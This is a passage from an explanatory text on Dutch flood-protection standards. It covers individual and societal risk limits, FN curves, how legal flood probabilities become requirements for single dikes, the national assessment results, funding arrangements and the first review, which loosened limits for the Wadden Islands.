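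The limit of 1 in 100,000 fits a scheme that Dutch flood specialists had developed from accident statistics. They assumed that the death rates a society tolerates show what it finds acceptable. They started from young men's risk of dying in traffic, about 1 in 10,000 per year, and multiplied it by a policy factor, β, which is higher for dangers that people choose and benefit from. TU Delft's chapter lists a β of 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory or a filling station for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). For flooding, this gives 1 in 100,000. Lifelong exposure to that risk would shorten an average life by about 11 days.

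Jongejan considers this kind of reasoning useful for spotting outliers and starting a debate, but notes that it equates what people accept with what they ought to accept. A poor man may drive an old, unsafe car to work because he has no other way to get there. It would be odd to conclude from this that the danger is acceptable.

Meeting the limit turned out to require a good deal of work. In 2008 Jongejan expected individual risk to be around or below 1 in 100,000 wherever the dikes were up to standard, based on a flood probability of about 1 in 1,000 and a mortality of 1 percent. The later national calculation found a considerable area above the limit, mainly along the lower rivers, in Groningen and in the south-west. According to *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a textbook chapter on the 2017 standards, the main reason was the high failure probability of the defences,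 around 1 in 100 per year. At the same mortality, this failure probability gives an individual risk ten times the limit.

### Disasters with many deaths

Societal risk is the chance per year of an event that kills many people at once. Analysts show it in an FN curve, a graph of the yearly probability (F) of an event with N or more deaths. To draw one, they list the possible floods with their probabilities and death tolls, then add up, for each N, the probabilities of all floods that would kill at least N people.

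Suppose, with invented figures, that an area can flood in three ways. A small flood with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year would kill 20 people, a larger one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would kill 300, and the worst, with a chance of 1 in 100,000, would kill 5,000. The chance of at least 20 deaths is the sum of all three chances, or 0.00111. The chance of at least 300 deaths is 0.00011, and the chance of at least 5,000 is 0.00001. The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per year, here 0.1, and half of it comes from the rarest flood.

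The curve for the whole country is harder to calculate because floods are not independent. One storm can break dikes in several places, while a breach upstream lowers the river and relieves the dikes downstream. *Technisch-inhoudelijke uitwerking van eisen aan primaire keringen* (Slootjes and van der Most, 2016) explains in its annexes that analysts calculated the curve with and without the relief downstream, and based the requirements on the version without it, which gives the higher risk. For the rivers, they also drew at random from 13 possible evacuations. In twelve of these, the authorities decide to evacuate one to four days ahead and the evacuation goes well, moderately or badly, and in the thirteenth the flood comes without warning.

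Analysts judge a curve by comparing it with a limit line of the form F = C / N^α, where C sets the line's height and α its steepness. If α is 1, an event with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, which TU Delft calls risk-neutral. If α is 2, the event must be a hundred times less likely. This is risk-averse because it treats a single disaster with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

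The Dutch check used orientation values from the same specialists who had devised the policy factor. Their rule for a hazard in the country as a whole is

E(N) + 3 · σ(N) ≤ 100 · β

where E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year and σ(N) is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the toll varies from year to year. The standard deviation makes the rule averse to disasters. A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths have the same expected toll, 0.01 per year, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. For a rare event with probability p, the standard deviation is close to N · √p and far larger than the expected value, so the rule reduces to

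p ≤ (100 · β / 3)² / N² ≈ 1,100 · β² / N²

This is a limit line with α = 2. The analysts chose a β of 1, the value for driving a car, for the national check. The formula then gives a limit of about once in 900 years for 1,000 deaths and about once in 90,000 years for 10,000 deaths.

Slootjes and van der Most report that the curve for the defences as they stood was far above this line. With every segment meeting the stricter of its individual and economic requirements, the curve was just below the line. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection gives the present chance of at least 1,000 deaths as 1 in 5,000 per year, and the chance of 10,000 deaths as about 1 in 100,000 per year once all defences comply.

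These two points are hard to reconcile with another official result, that the new standards make a flood with more than 1,000 deaths almost 50 times less likely. If the chance of such a flood was 1 in 5,000 before the standards, it would fall to about 1 in 250,000. A flood with 10,000 deaths would then be more likely than one with at least 1,000, which is impossible. The 1 in 5,000 figure makes more sense as the chance after the defences comply, which would put the earlier chance at around 1 in 100.

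The result of the check also depended heavily on β. The individual limit of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a β of 0.1, the value for an involuntary danger such as flooding. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* mentions that earlier work had proposed values between 0.1 and 1 for floods. Because β is squared, the line for 0.1 is a hundred times lower than the line for 1 and allows 10,000 deaths only once in 9 million years. The Dutch curve would have failed that test by a wide margin. The Expertise Network concludes that societal risk is low enough because the curve lies within the range of orientation values, but the curve is at the lenient end of that range.

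### Which criterion decides

For most segments, the standard is the lower of two flood probabilities, the economic optimum and the one required by the individual limit. According to the Expertise Network, the individual limit sets the standard for about a third of the segments. The economic calculation sets most of the strict standards along the rivers, on the coast of South Holland and in Flevoland, while the individual limit sets most standards in the south-west.

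Population affects the three criteria differently. If the number of people and the value of property behind a dike both double, the individual limit requires the same flood probability as before. The economically optimal probability halves, because the damage doubles. A risk-averse limit on societal risk would cut the permitted probability to a quarter. Such a societal limit therefore tends to be the strictest of the three where a flood could kill very many people.

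The national check did not require further tightening, but the government still made the standards for six dike segments one class, or about three times, stricter. All six are in the south-west, where the large rivers meet the sea, and they include parts of the Alblasserwaard and the Island of Dordrecht. Their standards had been lenient given the number of people who could die there. This can happen where dikes are expensive to strengthen, because high costs make the economic standard less strict and the individual limit does not depend on how many people could die.

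To find such places, the analysts gave each segment a score by multiplying its flood probability by the square of the expected number of deaths. For example, two segments had a calculated standard of 1 in 10,000, but a breach would kill an estimated 1,773 people in the western Alblasserwaard and 282 on the island of Tholen. Because deaths are squared, the western Alblasserwaard's score is about 40 times as high, although its death toll is only about six times as high.

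The analysts had considered other ways to use societal risk, such as basing each standard only on the number of deaths a breach would cause. This method would have been easy to explain and could also have kept the national curve below the line. But it would have allowed more frequent floods in places where few people would die, and the expected number of deaths per year would have been higher.

Administrators then made some standards stricter than calculated and a few more lenient. They also took account of nationally important infrastructure, such as the nuclear power plant at Borssele, where the maximum flood probability is 1 in 1,000,000. Slootjes and van der Most expect that, once all defences comply, no neighbourhood will exceed the individual limit and floods with more than 100 deaths will be 15 to 20 times less likely than before.

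### Chemical plants and earthquakes

The Dutch limit for industrial hazards such as chemical plants is ten times stricter than the flood limit, at 1 in 1,000,000 per year, and applies to homes, schools and hospitals. Under the rules that Jongejan described in 2008, the authorities refuse a permit for a new plant or housing project that would put such buildings where the risk exceeds this limit. The industrial calculation assumes an unprotected person who is always there and cannot escape, while the flood calculation allows for evacuation. Where 90 percent of residents are expected to leave in time, someone who always stays behind may therefore face a flood risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the industrial limit.

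For societal risk, each plant had an FN guideline of F = 0.001 / N², where F is the chance per year of an accident with N or more deaths. An accident with 10 or more deaths should have a chance of no more than 1 in 100,000 per year, and one with 100 or more deaths no more than 1 in 10 million. The authorities could permit a plant that exceeded the guideline, but had to give their reasons. Even if 1,000 plants were exactly at the guideline, their combined chance of an accident with 10,000 deaths would be 1 in 100 million per year, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for floods.

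Gas extraction in the province of Groningen has caused earthquakes since 1986. The government eventually set the limit on individual risk there at 1 in 100,000, the same as for floods. Meeting the industrial limit would have meant demolishing and rebuilding houses in an area with some 200,000 homes, which the government considered too intrusive and expensive.

In a letter to parliament in April 2013, the government defended the more lenient flood limit by arguing that floods have a natural cause while industrial accidents are man-made, and that reducing the risk further would cost too much. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* adds that floods threaten far more people than industrial accidents do. In the scheme with the policy factor, people behind dikes also get some benefit from living in a prosperous delta, while a factory's neighbours get none from the danger it creates.

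The earthquakes are man-made but have the same limit as floods, so the difference between natural and man-made hazards cannot explain the pattern. Cost can, because the government set the stricter limit where it could keep homes and plants apart at a reasonable price, and the more lenient one where it would have had to rebuild houses or strengthen long stretches of dike. Deciding that this was too costly was also a judgement about priorities. The first Delta Commission thought it reasonable to spend about 0.5 percent of national income a year on its works, while the country spent about 0.15 percent on flood defences in the early 21st century.

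Jongejan sees nothing wrong with accepting more risk where safety is more expensive. By his estimates, societal risk was much higher for floods than for industrial activities, but he warns that this alone does not justify moving money from industrial safety to flood protection. The decision should depend on how much an extra euro achieves in each field. This argument works well for societal risk, where the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible with the money available. It is weaker for the individual limit, which exists to protect people who would be neglected if decisions were based only on costs and benefits.

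### The dispute over FN criteria

An FN criterion is a limit line that a plant, a transport route or a country has to meet. One argument for these criteria is that a disaster also affects people who were never in danger. An explosion at an LPG station would alarm people all over the country, and Jongejan counts that anxiety as a real loss. A plant owner and the nearest residents would leave it out if they agreed on a level of risk between themselves. Very large accidents may also damage a community's ability to function. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves this out because it values 100 deaths at 100 times one death, or 100 million euros at 1 million euros per life. If the value rose with the square of the number of deaths, it would be 10 billion euros, and deaths could dominate the calculation for Dutch dikes.

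Jongejan nevertheless found that FN criteria can contradict the preferences they are supposed to express. A regulator might weigh accidents by the square of the number of deaths, and barely accept a plant with a 1 in 100 chance of 10 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths. Each accident contributes 1 to the total (0.01 × 10² and 0.0001 × 100²), so the highest acceptable total is 2. If engineers rule out the larger accident, the regulator should then accept a 2 in 100 chance of the smaller one, since the total is still 2. But an FN criterion drawn to fit the original plant allows only about a 1 in 100 chance of 10 or more deaths, so the regulator would have to reject a plant that is just as acceptable by the regulator's own weighting.

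Whether a risk counts as acceptable can also depend on how the activity is divided. If every plant has to meet the same limit, an owner can make an unacceptable plant acceptable by splitting it into two companies, without reducing the danger. The Dutch guideline for transporting hazardous materials applied to each kilometre of a route. Jongejan compared a route on which all 25 kilometres just met the guideline with one on which a single kilometre exceeded it by a factor of five and the other 24 had very low risk. Only the first route was acceptable under the guideline, although the second was safer overall.

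Jongejan also objects that a uniform line ignores differences in cost. The government developed its guideline for LPG stations, which are much alike, and then extended it to refineries and other plants. A former senior official told him that politicians had not thought it feasible to give other businesses a more lenient rule than the stations had. The government let Schiphol airport exceed the line because compliance would have cost too much. Jongejan disagrees with the common defence that a uniform line is fair. He argues that individual limits are meant to ensure fairness between people, while limits on societal risk serve efficiency and should therefore vary with the cost of reducing the risk.

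He still considered FN criteria practical for striking a rough balance, since a full cost-benefit analysis takes time and money and the social effects of a disaster are very hard to value. For dikes, he suggested showing decision-makers the financial results and the FN curves together and letting them weigh the two. The 2017 standards come close to this. The analysts drew one curve for the whole country, which does not depend on how the dikes are divided into segments, and the government decided separately which places needed more protection.

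## From a legal standard to requirements for a single dike

Each dike segment's standard is a yearly probability, such as 1 in 10,000, based on economic calculations, limits on loss of life and political choices. Builders can't work directly from a probability and inspectors can't measure it on a dike, so engineers translate it into requirements for particular places, such as how much stronger a slope has to be than the forces acting on it.

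### What the legal figure covers

The figures are in an annex to a government decree, the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*. The legal maximums range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000, according to the annex as published by IPLO (2024), the government's information desk for environmental law. About 50 segments have the most lenient maximum, most of them along the Meuse in the south, and only the segment at Borssele has one stricter than 1 in 100,000. Other published accounts give different ranges. The text of the Expertise Network for Flood Protection starts at 1 in 1,000, although its own map shows segments at 1 in 100. *Implementing risk based flood defence standards* (Slomp, 2016) gives 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000, which fits the alert values better than the legal maximums.

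The legal definition of a flood requires deaths or substantial economic damage, but leaves "substantial" open because that depends on the place. The Expertise Network's working rule is that a neighbourhood has not flooded if the average water depth there stays below 0.2 metres. Experience shows that deaths and large-scale damage begin at about that depth. Engineers may depart from the rule if they can justify doing so.

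This definition distinguishes a flood from damage to a dike. Part of the landward slope can slide away while the dike still holds back the water. Water can also pour over an intact dike and flood the land behind it. If a lock gate fails but the canals behind it can hold the water, there is no flood in the legal sense.

The limit applies to each year separately, so a dike manager cannot offset a dangerous year with several safe ones. By contrast, Dutch building rules set limits for longer periods, such as 50 years, within which the yearly probability may vary.

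### Load and strength

To find out how likely a dike is to fail, engineers compare the load on it with its strength. The load includes water pressure, waves and the flow of water through or under the dike. The strength depends on properties such as the dike's height and the friction between grains of soil. The comparison takes the form of a limit state function:

Z = R − S

R is the strength and S is the load, so the dike fails when Z is below zero. Engineers know neither quantity exactly, so they assign a probability to every combination of load and strength. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations in which Z is below zero.

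Suppose, with invented figures, that a river has a 1 in 100 chance per year of exceeding 4 metres and a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 5 metres. Engineers are 90 percent sure that the dike will hold until the water reaches 5 metres. They see a 10 percent chance that a weak layer in the soil will make it fail at 4 metres. The failure probability is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019

or about 1 in 530 per year. The weak layer probably does not exist, yet it accounts for more than half of the total.

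A fragility curve shows the chance that a dike will fail at each water level. The curve rises steeply near the level the dike was designed for when the failure comes from water running over the top. It rises gradually for failures in the soil, because the strength of the ground is much less certain, and the dike may give way at a moderate water level or survive a very high one.

### How dikes fail

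Engineers call each way a dike can fail a failure mechanism and analyse it with its own limit state function. In overtopping, waves or high water run over the crest and wear away the landward slope. Piping removes sand from under the dike. In macro-instability, a large part of the slope slides. High water raises the pressure in the soil, which reduces the friction between the grains until the slope can no longer support itself. The riverside slope can also slide, usually when the water drops quickly after a flood.

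Waves and currents can also erode the outer slope once they have damaged its protective layer of stone, asphalt or grass. Water seeping through the dike can loosen the surface of the landward slope. The main danger to dunes is that a storm washes away too much sand. Locks and storm surge barriers can break or fail to close in time, and closing them in time depends on people and machinery as well as materials.

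These mechanisms affect one another. For example, a small slide can remove the grass that protects the slope against overtopping. Objects on the dike can also damage it. A falling tree can tear a hole in the slope with its roots, and a leaking pipeline can weaken the surrounding soil.

### Dividing the permitted probability

The legal limit covers all these mechanisms together. But in 2016, specialists could not yet calculate the probability of each one and combine the results into a single figure for a segment, so they divided the permitted probability among the mechanisms in advance. They call this division a failure probability budget. The table shows the standard budget for dikes in the 2017 assessment rules, applied to a segment with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

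| Mechanism | Share of the limit | Permitted probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow and overtopping | 24% | 1 in 42,000 |
| Piping under the dike | 24% | 1 in 42,000 |
| Damage to the outer layer and erosion | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Macro-instability | 4% | 1 in 250,000 |
| Locks and other structures: failure to close | 4% | 1 in 250,000 |
| Locks and other structures: piping | 2% | 1 in 500,000 |
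| Locks and other structures: structural failure | 2% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Everything else | 30% | 1 in 33,000 |

Making the shares add up to 100 percent is cautious. The same high water drives several mechanisms, so the chance that at least one of them occurs is smaller than the sum of their separate chances.

Managers may choose another division as long as the total stays within 100 percent. Where preventing slides is expensive, a manager can give macro-instability a larger share and hold the other mechanisms to stricter limits. The Expertise Network warns that only large shifts are worthwhile, since doubling or halving a share hardly changes the dimensions of a dike. It says a share of 24 percent has practically the same effect as any share between 10 and 50 percent. Adjustments are therefore useful mainly for mechanisms with very small shares.

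A similar choice arises between improving a storm surge barrier and reinforcing the dikes behind it. Four barriers have a separate limit on the chance that they fail to close when needed. The government tightened this limit from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,500 for the barrier in the Hollandsche IJssel, near Rotterdam, with a decree in the Staatsblad (2025). A more reliable barrier reduces the load on the dikes along the river, so they need less reinforcement. According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerp van een algemene maatregel* (2025), improving the barrier costs considerably less than the dike works it avoids.

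### The length effect

Each share still applies to a whole segment, and segments range from 200 metres to 47 kilometres. A longer dike has more places where the soil may be weak, so it is more likely to fail somewhere. *Levee system reliability modeling* (Roscoe, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) defines this length effect as the failure probability of the segment divided by that of a single cross-section.

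The effect is strong for piping and slides, because the soil can change over short distances. It is much weaker where the water level is decisive, since neighbouring stretches of dike face the same water. Engineers therefore have to divide the limit among the mechanisms before they correct for length. For slides and piping they use the formula

requirement for one cross-section = limit × share / (1 + a · L / b)

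Here L is the length of the segment, a is the fraction of it that is sensitive to the mechanism, and b is the distance over which the soil behaves as a single piece. Stretches further apart than b can be weak or strong independently of each other.

TU Delft's *Pipelines in dikes*, a student exercise, supplies a full set of inputs for slides. The segment is 20 kilometres long and has a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, of which slides may use 4 percent. One third of the length is sensitive, and each independent piece is 50 metres long. The calculation has three steps:

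Limit for slides anywhere in the segment: 0.04 × 1/10,000 = 1/250,000

Correction for length: 1 + (1/3 × 20,000 / 50) ≈ 134

Requirement for one cross-section: 1/250,000 / 134 ≈ 1/34,000,000

The chance that a slope at any one place in the sensitive part slides and causes a flood must therefore be no more than about 1 in 34 million per year. For piping, the engineers who calibrated the rules recommended treating the whole length as sensitive, with independent pieces of 350 metres. With a share of 24 percent, the limit for the same dike would then be about 1 in 2.4 million per year at each cross-section.

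Because of the length effect, how strict a standard is depends partly on the length of the segment. If the government split a segment with a limit of 1 in 1,000 into three equal parts and gave each a limit of 1 in 3,000, the limits would look stricter, but the dike would need the same dimensions as before to guard against weaknesses in the soil.

The correction for length has caused trouble in practice. The Kennisplatform Risicobenadering, a partnership of the water authorities and the ministry, advises against calculating with sections shorter than about 50 metres for slides or 100 metres for piping, because the models describe pieces of dike of roughly that size. *Handelingsperspectief lengte-effect per vak* (2020), from the ministry's water safety department, told assessors that the regulation and the official software were inconsistent in how they combined results. Later calibration against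 field data suggested a much smaller length effect than the 2017 rules assume. If that is right, the requirement for each cross-section is stricter than necessary.

### From a small probability to a safety factor

Engineers require a safety factor because a probability of 1 in 34 million is too small to confirm by observing a slope. For slides, this factor is the soil's resistance divided by the forces that push the slope down, calculated with cautious values for the soil and the water. In the calibration behind the 2017 rules, a probability of 1 in 34 million corresponds to a safety factor of about 1.3. A designer can meet this requirement, for instance by making the slope gentler, and an assessor can check it with soil data.

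A probability of 1 in 10,000 at the cross-section would correspond to a safety factor of just over 1.0. Making the requirement more than 3,000 times stricter takes only about a quarter more strength. Doubling the share of the limit given to slides, from 4 to 8 percent, would lower the factor only from 1.30 to 1.28. Lopez de la Cruz, Calle and Schweckendiek derived the safety factor for piping in the same way, by correcting for length and then calibrating the factor against the failure probability.

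Older rules had no such link to a probability. For a long time, Dutch engineers assessed piping with Bligh's rule of 1910, which was based on failures of brickwork dams in India. It required a minimum ratio between the distance water has to travel under the dike and the difference in water level across the dike. Dikes that met the rule may well have been safe, but the rule did not measure how safe they were.

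The 2017 assessment started with simple decision rules, went on to safety factors where necessary and ended with a full calculation of probabilities. Safety factors have to work for many different dikes, so they are sometimes stricter than a particular dike requires. A full calculation can then show that the dike complies after all. IPLO's *Handleiding overstromingskansanalyse dijken dammen deel 2 piping* (2023) gives managers more freedom to choose the model that suits their dike. It also has them consider the whole sequence of events that leads to a flood, whereas many models stop at an early stage of failure and leave out the strength the dike still has at that point.

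### Why there are two values

A dike becomes less safe as water levels rise, the land sinks and the dike ages, so segments have an alert value as well as a maximum permissible probability. Preparations for reinforcement can begin once a dike passes the alert value. According to Helpdesk Water's *Bijlage I Procedure*, part of the 2017 assessment rules, the aim is to finish the work before the dike passes the maximum.

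The decree requires managers to meet the maximum from 1 January 2050, with exceptions for cases such as disproportionate cost. They monitor the alert value but don't have to meet it. Designers also use the maximum. A new dike has to meet it in every year of its intended life, so it has to start out safer than the law requires.

For most segments the alert value is about three times stricter than the maximum. At Hoek van Holland, where 33 centimetres of height changes the exceedance probability by a factor of e, a threefold change corresponds to about 36 centimetres. If the sea rose by a metre per century relative to the land, it would use up that margin in 36 years. At 22 centimetres per century, the rate Eijgenraam used for the recent past, it would take about 165 years. A large reinforcement takes 15 to 25 years, so the margin leaves enough time even if the sea rises quickly. However, this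 estimate covers only the water level, and a dike can also weaken.

The gap offers no such protection when new information shows that the soil is weak. In the invented example, a survey that confirmed the weak layer would immediately raise the failure probability from 1 in 530 to 1 in 100. A dike could go from meeting its alert value to exceeding its maximum on the day the results came in. About 25 segments have no gap because their alert and maximum values are equal. Since most primary defences do not yet meet the new standards, the alert value often cannot serve as an early warning.

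### Treating ignorance as probability

The weak layer in the example is either there or not, but the engineers don't know which. Whether their uncertainty should count towards the flood probability depends on what probability means. To a frequentist, it is the share of a long series of trials in which something happens. On this view, the true flood probability of a dike is an unknown fact, and an assessor can say only how likely the dike is to meet the standard.

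The Dutch rules treat the flood probability as a judgement based on available knowledge, which is the Bayesian interpretation. Uncertainty about the soil therefore counts in the same way as uncertainty about next winter's storms, and the assessor can give a single answer on whether a dike meets its standard. Another assessor may reach a different answer. The Expertise Network relies on shared data, second opinions and established practice to resolve these disagreements.

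Under this approach, poor knowledge can cause a dike to fail its assessment. Soil measurements are often tens or even hundreds of metres apart, and the ground between them remains uncertain. A survey may therefore be an alternative to reinforcement, but it can also show that the dike is weaker than estimated. In the example, it has a 90 percent chance of lowering the estimated failure probability to 1 in 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of raising it to 1 in 100. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average to the original 0.0019. The survey is useful because the manager can then spend money on the dikes that turn out to be weak. Under IPLO's *Draaiboek LBO-2*, the guide to the second national assessment, managers accordingly monitor the water and the dike and determine the flood probability when new insights arise.

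High water can also provide such insights. When the operators of a new dam fill its reservoir for the first time and the dam holds, engineers judge a breach much less likely than before, although the dam has not changed. Suppose the river in the example rises to 4.5 metres and the dike holds. A dike with the weak layer would have failed at 4 metres, so the engineers can rule the layer out and lower the failure probability from 1 in 530 to 1 in 1,000. Real evidence is seldom this clear and usually only makes the unfavourable assumptions less likely. If the river had stopped at 3.5 metres, the engineers would have learned nothing about the weak layer, because the dike would have held with or without it.

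## How the Dutch standards are checked, funded and revised

The organisation that manages a dike also assesses whether the dike meets its standard. The 21 water boards and Rijkswaterstaat must assess all their primary defences at least once every twelve years and report to the minister of infrastructure. The Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT) supervises the assessments on the minister's behalf, and the minister reports the outcome to parliament. The Flood Protection Programme, a joint effort of the state and the water boards, pays for most of the reinforcement that follows.

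According to ILT's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023), the inspectorate checks whether the manager followed the ministry's rules but does not assess the dikes itself. If the manager followed the rules, ILT issues a declaration of conformity, which the manager needs to get money from the programme. The provinces used to do this supervision. In its evaluation of the law, *Evaluatie wijzigingen ten aanzien van waterveiligheid in de Waterwet* (2024), the consultancy Decisio credits the national inspectorate with helping managers finish good assessments on time.

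Water boards have little financial reason to hide a weak dike, since others pay most of the cost of reinforcing it. But the supervision is not fully independent, because the minister is responsible for both ILT and Rijkswaterstaat. Rijkswaterstaat still gave failing grades to two segments that contain its own storm surge barriers, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam and the Ramspol barrier.

### The first assessment under the new standards

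Between 2017 and the end of 2022, the managers assessed all 3,500 kilometres of primary defences, which ILT counts as 237 segments. They gave each segment one of five grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of segments |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | Easily meets the alert value | 3% |
| A | Meets the alert value | 25% |
| B | Meets the legal maximum but not the alert value | 10% |
| C | Does not meet the legal maximum | 36% |
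| D | Falls far short of the legal maximum | 26% |

Of the segments, 38 percent met the legal standard and 62 percent did not. The grades are rough because the software could not yet calculate precise flood probabilities and showed only approximately how far a segment was from its limit. Forty-nine segments received provisional grades, which managers could give if they could show that a segment did not belong in category D. Managers have until 2028 to complete these assessments.

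The weakest point, or a combination of weak points, determines the grade of a whole segment, so a single lock can make a long dike fail its assessment. But the length that needed work was also high. The managers first estimated it at almost 2,000 kilometres, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023), a letter to parliament. Before the new standards, the estimate was about 1,500 kilometres.

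The dunes along the North Sea passed almost everywhere, while most segments along the Meuse in Noord-Brabant and Gelderland were rated D. An earlier programme had given the rivers more room, which lowered water levels and mainly solved the problem of dikes that were too low. Newer knowledge showed that many of these dikes were also too weak.

The minister wrote that the result was as expected, because the standards allow for the population, economy and climate of 2050. This is a good explanation for segments where the economic calculation sets the standard, since that calculation uses the damage expected in 2050, but not for the roughly one third where the limit on individual risk sets it. That limit depends on neither wealth nor the number of residents, so a dike that does not meet it exposes people to too much risk today.

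The models may have made the dikes look weaker than they are. Some calculated flood probabilities were higher than the managers expected from experience, which the minister attributed partly to cautious assumptions and the limits of the models. ILT adds that more refined calculations often show dikes to be stronger. But by the government's own estimate, many people lack the minimum level of protection. Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Hoofdlijnen Deltaprogramma 2026* estimates that 80 percent of people had it in 2020 and projects that 83 percent will have it in 2030. The remaining 17 percent would have to gain it in the following twenty years.

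### What follows from a failing grade

A failing segment can legally stay in use because managers do not have to meet the legal maximum until 1 January 2050. Until then, they have a general duty of care, which includes regular inspections, maintenance and emergency plans. The manager of a failing segment must also make it as safe as possible with the means available until it is reinforced. ILT's examples include watching the dike at high water, preparing sandbags, practising lock closures and measuring how the dike behaves.

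The minister assured parliament in the 2023 letter that the duty of care keeps the country safe in the meantime. Maintenance is sometimes enough to bring a dike up to standard, but elsewhere the risk can stay well above the limit for decades.

The authorities can refuse a permit to a chemical plant that is too dangerous, but taking a weak dike out of use would make a flood more likely. Their options are to move the residents or reinforce the dike, and a large reinforcement takes 15 to 25 years. A distant deadline allows time for this work and lets the reinforcement programme start with the most urgent dikes. In 2023 the programme was working on 936 kilometres of dikes, and most of the projects had started.

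Managers will assess all defences twice more before the 2050 deadline, from 2023 to 2034 and from 2035 to 2046. If they first find a serious weakness near the end of the last round, a large project to repair it could not be finished in time.

### Who pays, and how much

The state pays half the cost of the programme. The water boards together pay 40 percent, and the board that carries out a project pays the last 10 percent of its cost. This arrangement dates from 2014 and followed large overruns and delays in an earlier programme. A board receives a subsidy based on the estimated cost of its project and bears the risk if the work costs more. Legislators expected this risk and the 10 percent share to encourage the boards to keep costs down.

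Decisio found that the boards protect themselves against overruns by estimating high. Suppose a board estimates a project at 100 million euros and receives 90 million. If the work costs 91 million, the board pays 1 million, or about 1 percent. The result across the programme was similar, with the boards' own share at 1.1 percent instead of 10. The state therefore paid about 55 percent of the costs, the water boards together 44 percent and the board with the project 1 percent. Money left over goes into a reserve for later reinforcements, but the incentive to save has largely disappeared. Decisio recommended sharing the risk of overruns differently so that the boards would dare to make tighter estimates. It advised against changing the law again so early in the programme.

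The expected cost of all reinforcements up to 2050 has risen sharply. The 2014 estimate was 8.5 to 13.8 billion euros. The 2023 estimate was about 24 billion, with a 70 percent chance that the cost would be between 15.7 and 32.9 billion. Part of the increase is general inflation, since the first estimate is in 2013 prices and the second in 2023 prices. The programme had aimed for 7 million euros per kilometre, but the average estimate was now 12.1 million. At 450 million euros a year, the state and the water boards would contribute 12.6 billion between 2023 and 2050, about half of what they were expected to need.

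*Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026) reports that by January 2026, after ten years of work, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike that needed reinforcement met the standard. That is 16 percent, compared with the 7 percent Decisio gave in November 2024. Some of the difference comes from the smaller total, since 230 kilometres would be less than 12 percent of the almost 2,000 kilometres estimated in 2023.

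The programme has completed an average of 23 kilometres a year. To finish the remaining 1,170 kilometres by 2050, it would have to complete almost 49 a year. The pace will probably increase, because many projects are still in preparation and not yet in the total. But the minister reported that costs were rising faster than inflation and that projects did not always reach their milestones.

The state and the water boards have therefore agreed to change the programme, including through more central direction, standard designs and a different division of risks. They will also provide an extra 2.5 billion euros up to 2036. This is less than a quarter of the 11.4 billion euro shortfall implied by the 2023 figures, although that shortfall is very uncertain and covers the years up to 2050. In September 2026, *Deltaprogramma 2027* (Nationaal Deltaprogramma, 2026) kept the goal of basic protection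 for everyone by 2050 but concluded that work on flood safety had to be stepped up.

### The first review of the standards

The government has to review the standards every twelve years to see whether they are still appropriate. Deltares carried out the technical work for the first review, and the minister reported the outcome to parliament in January 2025. There was no reason to change the standard for most segments, but 36 qualified for reconsideration. A year later, the minister proposed new legal maximums for eleven of them.

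| Location | Present maximum per year | Proposed maximum per year |
|---|---|---|
| River Waal, two segments | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Hollandsche IJssel, one segment | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Texel, first segment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Texel, second segment | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vlieland | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Terschelling, first segment | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Terschelling, second segment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
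| Ameland | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Schiermonnikoog, two segments | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

All the proposed limits are more lenient than the present ones. The main reasons on the Hollandsche IJssel are the more reliable storm surge barrier and new flood simulations. A second segment there could also get a more lenient limit, but only if Rijkswaterstaat can guarantee an emergency closure when the normal procedure fails. The reasons on the Wadden Islands, off the north coast, are new simulations and a different assumption about evacuation.

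The other 24 segments are in the Meuse valley in Limburg. Many of them protect places where a flood has no realistic chance of killing anyone, so the minister questioned whether they should count as primary defences. The minister postponed a decision on them in order to consult the local authorities.

Under a more lenient limit, several dikes that the managers have just reinforced will meet the law for longer. Members of parliament asked whether this extends a dike's life only on paper, and whether islanders might find that cynical. The dike does stay the same, and the government accepts a higher chance that it fails. Whether residents are worse off than they were promised depends on the new estimates of what a flood would do. The question matters most on Schiermonnikoog, where the new limit would make most of a planned reinforcement unnecessary.

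### How Schiermonnikoog went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100

The limit on individual risk is still 1 in 100,000 per year, but the government has changed the figures used to convert it into a flood probability. For the 2017 standards, analysts assumed that nobody on the islands would reach safety before the water came. Experts now consider it realistic that 50 to 60 percent would, according to the minister's answers to Bromet, De Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*.

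If 50 percent of people get away, the flood can be 1 / 0.5 = 2 times as likely for the same individual risk. If 60 percent get away, it can be 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely. The proposed limit is ten times as lenient as the present one, so a factor of 4 to 5 has to come from elsewhere:

10 / 2.5 = 4 and 10 / 2 = 5

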